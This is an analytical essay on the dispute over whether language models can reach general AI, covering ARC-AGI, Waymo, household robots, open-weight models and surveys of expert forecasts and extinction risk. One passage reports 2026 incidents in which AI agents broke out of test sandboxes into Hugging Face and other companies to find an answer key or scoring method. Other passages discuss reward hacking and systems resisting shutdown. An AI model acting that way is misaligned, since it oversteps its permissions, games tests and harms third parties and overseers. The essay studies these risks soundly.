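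Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis for nearly 12 years without AI, happened to release his attempt on the day of Alpöge's announcement. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that readers using AI soon found possible problems in Masullo's attempt.

This doesn't show that an LLM proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. But even the part that Alpöge credits to Claude seems to contradict LeCun's prediction, because Claude could not have retrieved those steps from a finished proof. LeCun could reply that he meant larger LLMs, not an LLM with reinforcement learning, a long search and a checker. That would preserve his claim about text prediction, but he would have to give up the broader claim about equipped systems that he made in his reply to Musk. Amodei's prediction was more accurate on mathematics, but his essay described AI that would outperform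 Nobel laureates in most fields, and this result covers one.

### Cars and household robots

LeCun's other examples, driving and household work, still seem to support his argument. Waymo's taxis, the best-known driverless ones, operate only in certain areas. Engineers call this level 4, one below the level-5 car in LeCun's post. In early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its own researchers had compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. So the cars probably drive more safely than people in those areas, but they needed far more practice than a teenager does.

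Self-driving cars find unusual situations harder. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. So many asked at once that the replies were delayed, and some cars stopped and blocked the street. A new driver would usually get across a junction without working lights. The episode fits LeCun's view that practice is a poor substitute for understanding, although part of the fault lay with Waymo's support system, which was not built to handle requests from a whole city.

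Driving is also an indirect test of LLMs, since Waymo's cars depend on cameras, radar, laser sensors, maps and software built for driving. Their need for data is better evidence about deep learning in general, which LeCun also uses, than about LLMs.

Robots are a closer test because some of them have a language model inside. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, which started from a model trained on text and images and then learned to control robot arms on wheels. Its training included about 400 hours of robots doing household tasks in around 100 places. The robots could then put dishes in a sink or make a bed in homes they had never been in, though they often made mistakes. This is more transfer than a critic of LLMs might have expected, but much less than LeCun's eight-year-old can do, and the company had chosen the chores. Later that year the robot maker 1X began taking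 orders for its home robot NEO, and planned to have a person operate it remotely for chores it hadn't learned.

### Checkable answers and plentiful practice

These results suggest that success depends on whether a program can tell good attempts from bad ones and whether the system can make many attempts quickly and with little harm from failure. Mathematics meets both conditions, because a failed proof uses up only computation and Lean can reject it without a person reading it. The ARC-AGI games are also quick to play and easy to score. Making many attempts is harder for a household robot, which can break the glass it is practising on and takes as long over each attempt as the chore requires.

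Cases that meet only one condition give some idea of how much each matters. LLMs have read enormous amounts of philosophy and can write more of it cheaply, but they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. This suggests that practice isn't enough without a reliable way to judge the results. When a robot does housework, a camera can usually show whether the dishes are in the sink, but practice is slow and expensive, and progress has also been slow. Both comparisons are imperfect because philosophy and housework differ from mathematics in many other ways.

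In his comments on Astra, Marcus predicted that it would do best where answers can be verified and would struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. Its near-perfect game score and its 41.4% on multi-step business workflows fit his prediction. But however much practice Claude had, it can't have included earlier proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so whatever it learned from other mathematics must have carried over. Human mathematicians also prepare for open problems by working on other mathematics.

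A bet that Marcus made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024 could settle part of the question. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours and turning arbitrary published proofs into formal ones. In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. The Riemann code doesn't automatically count, because Claude and Alpöge were formalising their own argument and the task is to formalise other people's. But it makes that task look much more achievable than it did in 2024.

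The next version of ARC-AGI could be more informative than further progress on the current one. If a model did as well as people on the first day, in a format its developers had never seen, it would be hard to argue that LLM-based systems succeed only after practice with the format. If models that had mastered the third version again started near zero, defenders would have to explain why so little of the skill carried over. The equivalent test for LeCun's argument is whether a robot controlled by a language model can do a chore it was never trained to do, in a stranger's kitchen. If such robots learned new chores from one or two demonstrations, he would lose his best remaining example. If they still needed hundreds of hours for each chore after several more years of better language models, defenders could no longer assume that progress in mathematics would spread to physical work.

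## Whether AI is less dangerous if language models are the wrong route

A robot that needs hundreds of hours of practice for each chore seems unlikely to take over the world. Many people draw that kind of comfort from the case against LLMs. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. LLMs cannot become general AI.
2. General AI is therefore far off.
3. Only general AI could cause a catastrophe.
4. A catastrophe is therefore far off too.

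Someone who accepts that LLMs cannot become general AI can still argue that AI is dangerous, because a replacement might come soon or much weaker systems could do great harm. LeCun can't rely on general AI being far off, since he is trying to build the replacement, but he has other reasons for being calm about the danger.

### Why LeCun isn't worried

LeCun thinks today's systems are too weak to endanger humanity. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”* (2026) reports that he described LLMs as very limited in what they can do at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026. Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* reports that he had said in June that AI spreads existing knowledge and doesn't yet produce new knowledge. November's mathematical results make that claim hard to maintain. Even if it were true, it would offer little reassurance about misuse, because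 a recipe for a nerve agent is existing knowledge. The risk of misuse depends on how much more a model helps than a search engine does, whether or not LLMs lead to general AI.

For future systems, he relies on the design in his 2022 position paper, in which a system predicts the outcomes of possible plans and gives each a cost. The builders would fix part of that cost permanently, so that later training couldn't change it. In simplified form, the system would choose the plan with the lowest

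task cost + w × constraint cost.

The task cost measures how far a plan falls short of the goal, the constraint cost measures the harm it is likely to do, and w sets how much the harm counts. LeCun's system would check every plan against its constraints before acting. This is an advantage over giving an LLM written instructions, which a clever user can sometimes persuade it to ignore.

Choosing the constraints is difficult. Suppose a kitchen robot must not cut anyone. If the weight w given to avoiding injury is moderate, the robot will accept some danger to people when the task matters enough. If w is enormous, it may never pick up a knife, because every movement carries some small risk. Engineers could instead forbid any plan with more than a one-in-a-million chance of injury, but the robot's safety would then depend on the accuracy of its predictions. If its world model leaves out a toddler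 behind the table as an unimportant detail, the constraint won't protect the toddler.

### The quarrel over open models

LeCun also thinks warnings about AI serve the companies that make them. NDTV reports that on 22 November 2026 he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" ever since GPT-2 to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. Open models, more precisely called open-weight models, have weights that anyone can download and run. GPT-2 is a good example for LeCun because OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the largest version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

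Amodei replies that a developer loses control of a model by releasing its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands." He added that the open models of the time carried fairly limited risks. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

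The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports his technical point, since users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and nobody can recall its weights once they are released. It also supports LeCun's claim that open models encourage research and competition. It puts the best open models less than a year behind closed models on prominent benchmarks, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want restrictions. LeCun also has a company to promote, and a commercial motive doesn't make Anthropic's warnings false.

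Amodei's denial doesn't fully answer LeCun, because a law can exclude open models without mentioning them. For example, no open-weight model could comply with a law that required developers to be able to withdraw a model from any user. On the other hand, LeCun told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A company might accept bad publicity in exchange for favourable laws, but the remark makes simple self-interest a less convincing explanation.

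### How soon a replacement could come

The essayist Scott Alexander, who helped Kokotajlo write a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, thinks a replacement for LLMs could come soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), he lists the main advances that led to today's LLMs and asks how big the missing one would have to be. LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs and the transformer, which dates from 2017, so Alexander considers another advance as big as the transformer.

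His figures fit Gott's rule for estimating how long something will last. If the last such advance came a years ago, the chance of waiting longer than t years for the next is

a / (a + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than three years for the next advance is 9/12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that it comes within three years, rising to 50% within nine. Alexander points out that many people who expect LLMs to reach general AI also think it will take three to five years.

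The result depends heavily on which advance we choose. The dates here are Alexander's, but he gives estimates only for the transformer and deep learning:

| The missing advance is as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years |
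| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | about 20 years | 59 years |

The list was also chosen with hindsight. It includes the transformer because of what people later built with it, and leaves out ideas that once looked just as promising but failed. The missing idea might already be published, as LeCun believes, or it might be unlike anything on the list.

A bigger problem is that the next advance as large as the transformer need not be the one that general AI requires, and one may not be enough. LeCun's own plan asks for learning from observation, planning, and world models at several time scales. We can extend the rule if we assume that such advances arrive at random, at a steady rate that nobody knows. The chance of at least k of them within t years is then

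(t / (a + t))^k.

With a = 9, the chance of two advances within three years is only about 6%. It reaches 25% after nine years. The chance of three advances reaches 25% after about fifteen years.

So Alexander's three years could easily be too short. But even if three advances are needed, they would have a one-in-four chance of arriving by the early 2040s. To show that general AI is far off, a critic would need a reason beyond the failure of LLMs to think that the missing ideas are unusually numerous or hard to find.

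Alexander thinks progress could be faster than the rule suggests, because the field has far more researchers than before and the laboratories already own a lot of computing power. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. His argument is fair if the new method runs on the same chips and learns from data that laboratories can collect quickly. If it had to learn from robots handling objects, a bigger data centre wouldn't provide that experience. Investors might also leave if LLMs stalled, as they did in earlier "AI winters".

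Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, has answered a similar point about AI winters. Byrnes agreed that there was "no guarantee" of continued progress, but argued that preparing for it does not require one, just as people buy flood insurance without a guarantee of a flood.

### A replacement that is harder to control

Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to reach general AI, and this makes him more worried. The summary of Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025) gives his estimate of the chance of doom as 90%. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that someone will discover a learning method that resembles the brain's. The brain shows that such a method exists, and he expects it to be fairly simple because the human genome is small.

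Byrnes guesses that training the new kind of system to human level could take as little computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. He also expects the step from its first impressive results to superintelligence to take at most about two years, and perhaps almost no time. Governments can find the giant data centres that train today's leading models. But if Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of system, and nobody would have much experience with weaker versions.

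Safety research on LLMs might not help much either. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and pick up ordinary human decency along with them. He illustrates this with made-up chances that a model will write a certain difficult proof:

- 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training
- 0.1% after pretraining
- 1% after training on human or AI feedback
- 30% after reinforcement learning with checkable answers

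Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by only 300. A brain-like system wouldn't imitate people like this. If it saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn what happens to people who queue, but it wouldn't acquire a wish to wait its turn. Its wishes would come from a reward that programmers had written, and programs often find unwelcome ways to earn rewards. Byrnes cites one that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A capable system might behave well only until it had a better option, so Claude's good behaviour would be little evidence of how such a system would behave.

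LeCun and Byrnes both expect a system that plans towards objectives, but they disagree about whether that makes it safer. LeCun thinks it does, because engineers can set the objectives and constraints. Byrnes thinks it removes the main reason today's systems behave decently. Byrnes's worry seems more pressing until somebody can write constraints that a very capable planner can't satisfy harmfully. He also complains that researchers trying to replace LLMs tend to present their work as safer, using words such as "controllability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

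The weakest part of Byrnes's argument is his prediction of a sudden breakthrough. A small genome limits how long the brain's recipe can be, but it doesn't show that the recipe is easy to find or that a graphics card could run it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where a lot of money can be made, though he mentions exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. If the replacement for language models improved gradually, developers could learn from its early failures. Some current safety work would also still be useful, because secure test environments and limits on an agent's permissions matter however the agent learned.

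Byrnes's made-up figures also make pretraining look more reassuring than it should. Much of the factor of 10⁴⁷ comes from learning to write sensible mathematics instead of gibberish. The remaining factor of 300, which turns a model that almost always fails into one worth using, comes from reinforcement learning, the kind of training he trusts least. He himself says we should worry more about LLMs as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities.

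### Danger from limited systems

Marcus denies that a system has to be generally intelligent to be dangerous. In a 2023 essay, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", he worried about mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. A rough formula shows why better models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem:

total harm = decisions × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average harm per uncaught error.

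Suppose a new model makes errors a tenth as often as the old one, so people use it for fifty times as many decisions. If nothing else changes, total harm rises fivefold. People may also check a better model less often, so more of its errors get through. Thousands of offices using the same model can also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human employees tend to make different mistakes.

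This is why Marcus can belittle LLMs and still demand strict rules for them. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for safety reviews before wide release, like the ones regulators require for medicines. In September 2026, on the day President Trump met technology executives, Marcus said that self-regulation was "not enough", according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). The following week he warned that AI would lead to deaths, as Moriarty reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

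Marcus makes a good case that limited systems could kill many people, but a much weaker case that they could cause extinction, because a faulty diagnosis or a crashed power grid has limited effects. Deliberate misuse could be worse, and unreliability offers only partial protection against it. An assistant that fails 95% of the time would be of little use to an employer, but an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. The main protection is that failed attempts may alert defenders.

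### What the break-ins of 2026 show

Several times in 2026, AI laboratories' agents accessed outside systems without permission. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, says the agents were looking for the answer key, though METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* adds that OpenAI later disclosed break-ins at several other companies.

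The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the episode a "canary in the coal mine". LeCun blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained the agents. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Brumfiel that the agents clearly understood they were solving the test in an unintended way, but "just did not seem to care".

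In both descriptions, the agents pursued a goal that people had given them and ignored limits that people took for granted. In an old thought experiment about AI risk, a machine told to make paper clips also does exactly what its makers asked, and destroys humanity in order to make more. LeCun's explanation therefore offers little reassurance about systems built to pursue objectives, including his own systems, unless their constraints cover what people forgot to say.

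He is probably right that better security would have prevented the break-ins. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem for anyone who finds this reassuring, because if human carelessness causes the danger, we also have to ask whether people can become careful enough. OpenAI failed to contain its agents even though it had strong reasons to do so.

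The break-ins count against the claim that only general AI can act harmfully on a large scale without being told to. Systems that LeCun considers very limited worked together, against their developer's wishes, and affected companies that had no part in the test. The break-ins are weak evidence about whether LLMs can become general AI, because the agents were working with software, where LLMs are strongest. Their success doesn't show that they could run a company or survive without people, or that they wanted power for its own sake.

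### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Bender and Hanna complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Their complaint is stronger if general AI is far off, because people harmed now would then have a better claim to the available time and money.

Swoboda and colleagues break this argument down into four claims: that talk about extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They find little evidence that it does any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what we would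 expect if the argument were right. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs are possible.

That seems right for the period they studied, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that reading about extinction didn't make people less worried about immediate harms. But their evidence predates the alarm of 2026, when the subject received far more political attention. One governor's decisions are also a small sample, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

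Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, works mainly on present harms. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, she says her organisation hasn't focused on AI that improves itself, because it is more concerned with technology already in people's lives. Yet she thinks both problems arise because developers make decisions too quickly. More time for safety testing could help with both. The two concerns compete more directly when a legislature has time for only one bill, or a regulator must choose between hiring specialists in discrimination and in cyberattacks. Researchers could look for signs of distraction by checking whether legislators' and regulators' work on present harms slowed after the break-ins.

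## How expert opinion divides and why it stays divided

Surveys support quite different conclusions about what most experts think about AI. They reached different people at different times, and small changes in the questions had large effects on the results.

### Are current methods enough?

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. When asked whether scaling up "current AI approaches" would produce general AI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

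News reports narrowed the claim to LLMs. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described the question accurately in its text, but its headline mentions only language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that the 76% had doubted LLMs, as did a photo caption in an AFP story by Barfield. The original wording covers more than LLMs and concerns only scaling up current methods. Someone who shares Sutskever's view that scaling alone is no longer enough could have answered "unlikely" without agreeing with LeCun that LLMs are a dead end.

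The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of an AI's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason as well as a person, which is close to Marcus's position. But 79% of the people who chose this topic called it relevant to their own research, so the group may include many who work on symbolic methods.

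The AAAI survey predates GPT-5 and the mathematical results of 2026. In a newer but much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 52.4% said general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the poll doesn't establish that most researchers think a breakthrough is needed. It also predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by six weeks.

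Surprisingly, 66% of the same researchers said that general AI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% must have given both answers. These people apparently expect the missing breakthrough to come soon, which Alexander also thinks is possible.

### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave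 that a 50% chance by 2116. The survey told both groups to ignore whether anyone would use the machines.

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Unlike the people asked about tasks, those asked about occupations first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of jobs that are hard to automate.

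The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and others gave a year for each of several probabilities. The first group's forecasts implied a 50% chance of machines that can do every task within 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the years given a 50% chance were now 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. About 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 responses. Staff at the leading laboratories were probably under-represented, since AI Impacts found its respondents through conferences and a journal where those laboratories now publish less.

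The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050.

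| Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
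| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 (Playtech) | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists already |

The groups and the definitions both differ, so we can't attribute the whole spread to wording. But the first two rows come from the same survey and still differ by 56 years.

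*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* criticises an earlier survey in which panel members had to match progress by the end of 2030 to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The survey had no option for members who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes.

### What a 10% risk of catastrophe means

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, but the average had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

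The median also doesn't show how much people disagree. The middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models mentioned experts, polls, forecasts or the like in 18% of their explanations, so they may largely be repeating published surveys. Someone who asks a chatbot could easily conclude that experts agree on 10%.

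Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, thinks the survey question's wording promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part in 2023, and he declined. If other people who find the question misguided also decline, the results will exaggerate concern. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could compare groups only by what they knew about the people who didn't answer, and they didn't know what those people thought of the question.

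A broader definition of catastrophe produces much higher estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without making human extinction more likely.

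Individual estimates are just as hard to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several from current and former laboratory staff. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could therefore be much lower if he expects governments to act.

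### Two outlooks

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that we can control. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, we can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster see AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

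The least worried respondents also knew least about the arguments for worry. Field's main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to the study's summary, only 21% had heard of it, but a table in the same study shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which implies that at least 37% knew a little more than the name. By either figure, many experts were unfamiliar with an idea that safety researchers treat as basic.

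Knowing little about AI safety may partly explain why they are calm, but worried people also have more reason to read about it. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in another result. Safety researchers were much more inclined than academics to agree that existing machine-learning methods can produce general AI, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale compared with 2.40, but people who expect general AI soon may go into safety work for that reason. The group of safety researchers was also very small, probably seven people, since all nine of its published averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the same fellowship in Cambridge.

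The AAAI report traces the gap in knowledge to the field's history. After several periods in which AI researchers promised too much and lost their funding, they learned to avoid speculating about the future. Before deep learning took off, many machine-learning researchers even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took up the long-term questions instead, so the arguments about future danger developed largely outside the departments where people built the systems.

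### Eight weeks of argument

If ignorance were the main cause, the two sides should move closer once they had heard each other out. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100. The results appeared in 2024:

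| | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The organisers found little sign that the groups still disagreed because of misunderstanding or lack of effort. The two sides also made fairly similar forecasts for the years up to 2030. One of the most informative questions the organisers found was whether an outside evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question would have narrowed the disagreement only slightly.

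Most of the disagreement was about the longer term and general assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics thought that big changes usually take a long time and that a claim as extreme as extinction needs very strong evidence. The worried experts thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous enough that anyone who called it safe should have to prove it. The groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes.

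Shared evidence may do little to bring the two groups closer together. Suppose something happens that both consider ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. Each group should multiply its odds by ten. The worried experts start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and move to 71%. The sceptics start at 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832, and move to about 1.2%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though both have responded correctly. To reach the 20% at which the worried experts started, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

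The experiment had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show whether people with moderate views would converge. It was also about the dangers of AI, so it is weak evidence on whether LeCun and Amodei could settle their dispute about LLMs.

### Facts, forecasts and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied people who had never debated each other, using language models to extract their arguments from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that didn't depend on any other. On average, 40.1% of the roots were about what causes what, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts, and only 11.1% about what is good or desirable.

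Those shares could just reflect what the guests talked about, so the researchers compared them with the mix of claims in the arguments. Forecasts were only 10.7% of the claims, but their share of the root disagreements was well over twice that. Claims about values made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the claims overall.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how it will develop. LeCun thinks capability will grow gradually and that well-behaved AI systems can help people recover from failures. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will modify themselves and that humanity may get no second chance. The debate about AI companions is instead about values. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't deny that a chatbot can make people less lonely, but he doubts that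 this is as valuable as a human relationship.

This study is limited because one interviewer chose the guests and language models did much of the interpreting, including guessing at premises that speakers had left out. Two human coders checked a sample of the arguments from thirty speakers. Still, like the eight-week experiment, the study found that the sides mostly want the same things but expect different events.

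Economists seem to disagree in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that someone can expect both rapid technical progress and slow social change.

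Disputes about forecasts should shrink as the forecast dates pass, but the evidence can still be hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models abruptly became better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A sceptic can therefore see a steady curve as a sign that nothing dramatic is coming, while someone more worried can think the same curve doesn't show when the next jump will occur.

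### Whose predictions came true

People on both sides have made confident predictions that failed. In January 2022 LeCun said on Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions like this correctly. In 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes, including its claim that a person who drank cranberry juice mixed with grape juice would die. They argued that more data would improve the imitation of language without producing trustworthy intelligence. Later models answer these questions easily, though Marcus can point out that they still make other strange mistakes.

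In early 2025 some participants in the AAAI survey told Live Science that benchmark scores were levelling off and that GPT-5 had not been released. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and scores kept rising.

Hinton made the best-known failed prediction on the other side. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. He told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He had treated reading scans, which is one of a radiologist's tasks, as nearly the whole job.

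Kokotajlo, Alexander and others graded the 2025 predictions in their scenario *AI 2027* and found that the measurable ones had come about at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three. Even so, a scenario that is off by a year could still be much closer to the truth than a forecast of general AI in 2098.

Both sides have also made accurate predictions. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted the rise of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on AI chip exports. In early 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, a price war and no reliable cure for hallucinations. He also predicted "no massive advance", with GPT-5 either disappointing or not appearing. Most of this was accurate, although the prediction of no massive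 advance looks doubtful now that we know how much came from the reasoning models of that autumn. In 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of learning without labels, with a little supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Developers later trained LLMs in roughly those proportions, though reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training.

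Ordinary researchers have predicted some AI advances too early and others too late. Respondents to AI Impacts' later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones it had asked about in 2016. But researchers surveyed in 2023 were far too cautious about mathematics. VentureBeat reports that they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top journals and 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Claude and Alpöge needed three years, although the survey asked about AI and Alpöge did much of the steering.

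*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the Riemann proof counts, the first group did better, but one event is weak evidence of who forecasts well, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

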